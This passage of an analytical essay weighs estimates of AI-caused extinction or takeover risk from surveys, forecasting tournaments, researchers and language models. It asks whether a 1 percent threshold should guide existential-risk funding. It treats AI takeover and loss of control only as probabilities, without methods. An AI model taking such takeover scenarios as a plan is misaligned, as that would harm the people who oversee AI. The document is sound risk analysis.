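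That is a reason to listen more to the experts about how fast AI will improve, but it is little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly.

When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, they also found that people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought that the format would affect the tournament's participants less, since many experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could move an estimate across the 1 percent threshold, so a committee should ask for estimates in both forms.

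### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent. People who go to such an event are presumably more worried than most.

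The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest figures from a standing panel, collected in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

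These figures are for a catastrophe, not specifically for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median for extinction from AI was about a fifth to a quarter of the median for a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratios still held, the 2026 answers would imply an extinction risk between 0.4 and 2.5 percent, a range that includes the 1 percent threshold. This rough conversion suggests that the newer panel's answers don't settle whether the risk exceeds the threshold. They also don't show that experts have become more alarmed, since the AI experts of 2022 gave 12 percent for such a catastrophe. However, the two panels contain different people, and the newer one answered separately for slow and rapid progress.

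Forecasters now expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers nine months later. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, experts' forecasts rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. By spring 2026, the most common view among superforecasters had changed from AI being the technology of the decade to AI being the technology of the century.

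In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI system would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. A few weeks later, forecasters were asked when a Western government would block the release of an AI system. Some cited Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

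It is less clear how much this should raise estimates of extinction risk. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070. If it did arrive by then, they put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. By 2026, the median superforecaster on the newer panel gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and thought that, if it came, it would probably come around 2047.

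Suppose a superforecaster now gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2070 and hasn't changed the other two numbers. The resulting risk is 0.6 percent by 2100, which is below the threshold, and 1.8 percent by 2200, which is above it. So the progress of those four years might not change this person's answer under the rule, but moving the end date from 2100 to 2200 would.

Some of the people closest to the technology give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic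 researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair warning against treating it as a measurement. But the lack of data doesn't make the figure too high, and the people giving such figures have seen systems that outsiders haven't. Still, only a handful chose to speak up, so their answers can't show what researchers in general believe. Figures also easily lose their meaning when repeated, as when Shendruk changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

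A survey can also show concern without giving a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Someone might want that whether they put the risk at 0.5 percent or 50 percent.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, in which 10 percent is a popular answer, so these are not 241 independent opinions, and their agreement may mostly reflect what people have written.

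### Two researchers at 1 percent

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent, which is roughly the threshold.

Belrose and Pope think AI will be easy to control because developers have far more power over an AI system than anyone has over a person. Developers can read and change every number inside it, run it repeatedly in invented situations, and adjust all of it whenever it does something they don't like. Parents and teachers have nothing like this control over children, most of whom still grow up fairly decent. Belrose and Pope also expect AI systems to learn human values early and easily, because those values are everywhere in the text the systems learn from.

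"AI is easy to control", a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and called it a tail risk, worth considering but not the main source of risk in the world. Belrose also argued that year that a pause in AI development would probably backfire. Neel Nanda, by contrast, thought that a 1 percent chance of extinction was enough to justify most of what effective altruists wanted to do about AI. The two figures differ in kind, since Nanda's was a lower bound and the essay's was a best guess, and people might survive a takeover. But much of the disagreement is about how to act on a 1 percent risk.

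A 1 percent risk, however, would be more than 13 times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war. If a takeover meant extinction, it would be by far the largest risk on their list. Belrose and Pope can avoid this conclusion if they are counting other kinds of harm, such as wars or the misuse of AI by governments. For a funder who cares only about extinction, their estimate supports working on AI more strongly than they seem to have intended.

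### Where the rule gives the right answer

| Case | Estimate | Under the 1 percent rule | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids wider than a kilometre | 1 in 120,000 for an impact this century | drop | searched for them and found 95 percent |
| Colliders | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000 (for the RHIC) | drop | reviewed the risk, then ran the experiments |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 this century, indirect effects uncertain | probably drop | governments spend heavily, existential risk funders mostly don't |
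| AI | 0.38 or 3 percent for extinction by 2100 | depends on whom you trust | both groups in the tournament gave it the most extra money |

The 1 percent threshold works best for colliders, at least when deciding whether to fund another safety study, because the probability of disaster is tiny and more funding would achieve little. It fails for asteroids, where the probability was also tiny but an inexpensive search could remove most of it. Checking only whether the risk is below 1 percent does not distinguish the two cases.

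For climate change, the rule gives a small existential risk funder reasonable guidance, but mainly because others already spend so much on the problem. If they all stopped, the probability of extinction might hardly change, but the funder would have much more reason to contribute.

For AI, the rule makes an all-or-nothing choice depend on a disputed probability. The funder could instead ask how much of the risk a $1 billion programme would have to remove to save more people alive today than the health programmes would. The answer is about 0.66 percent of the risk at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, and about 0.08 percent of the risk at the experts' estimate of 3 percent. A programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would be worth funding on either estimate, and one that removed 0.01 percent on neither. The funder needs to know which group is right only if a programme would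 remove between about 0.08 and 0.66 percent of the risk.
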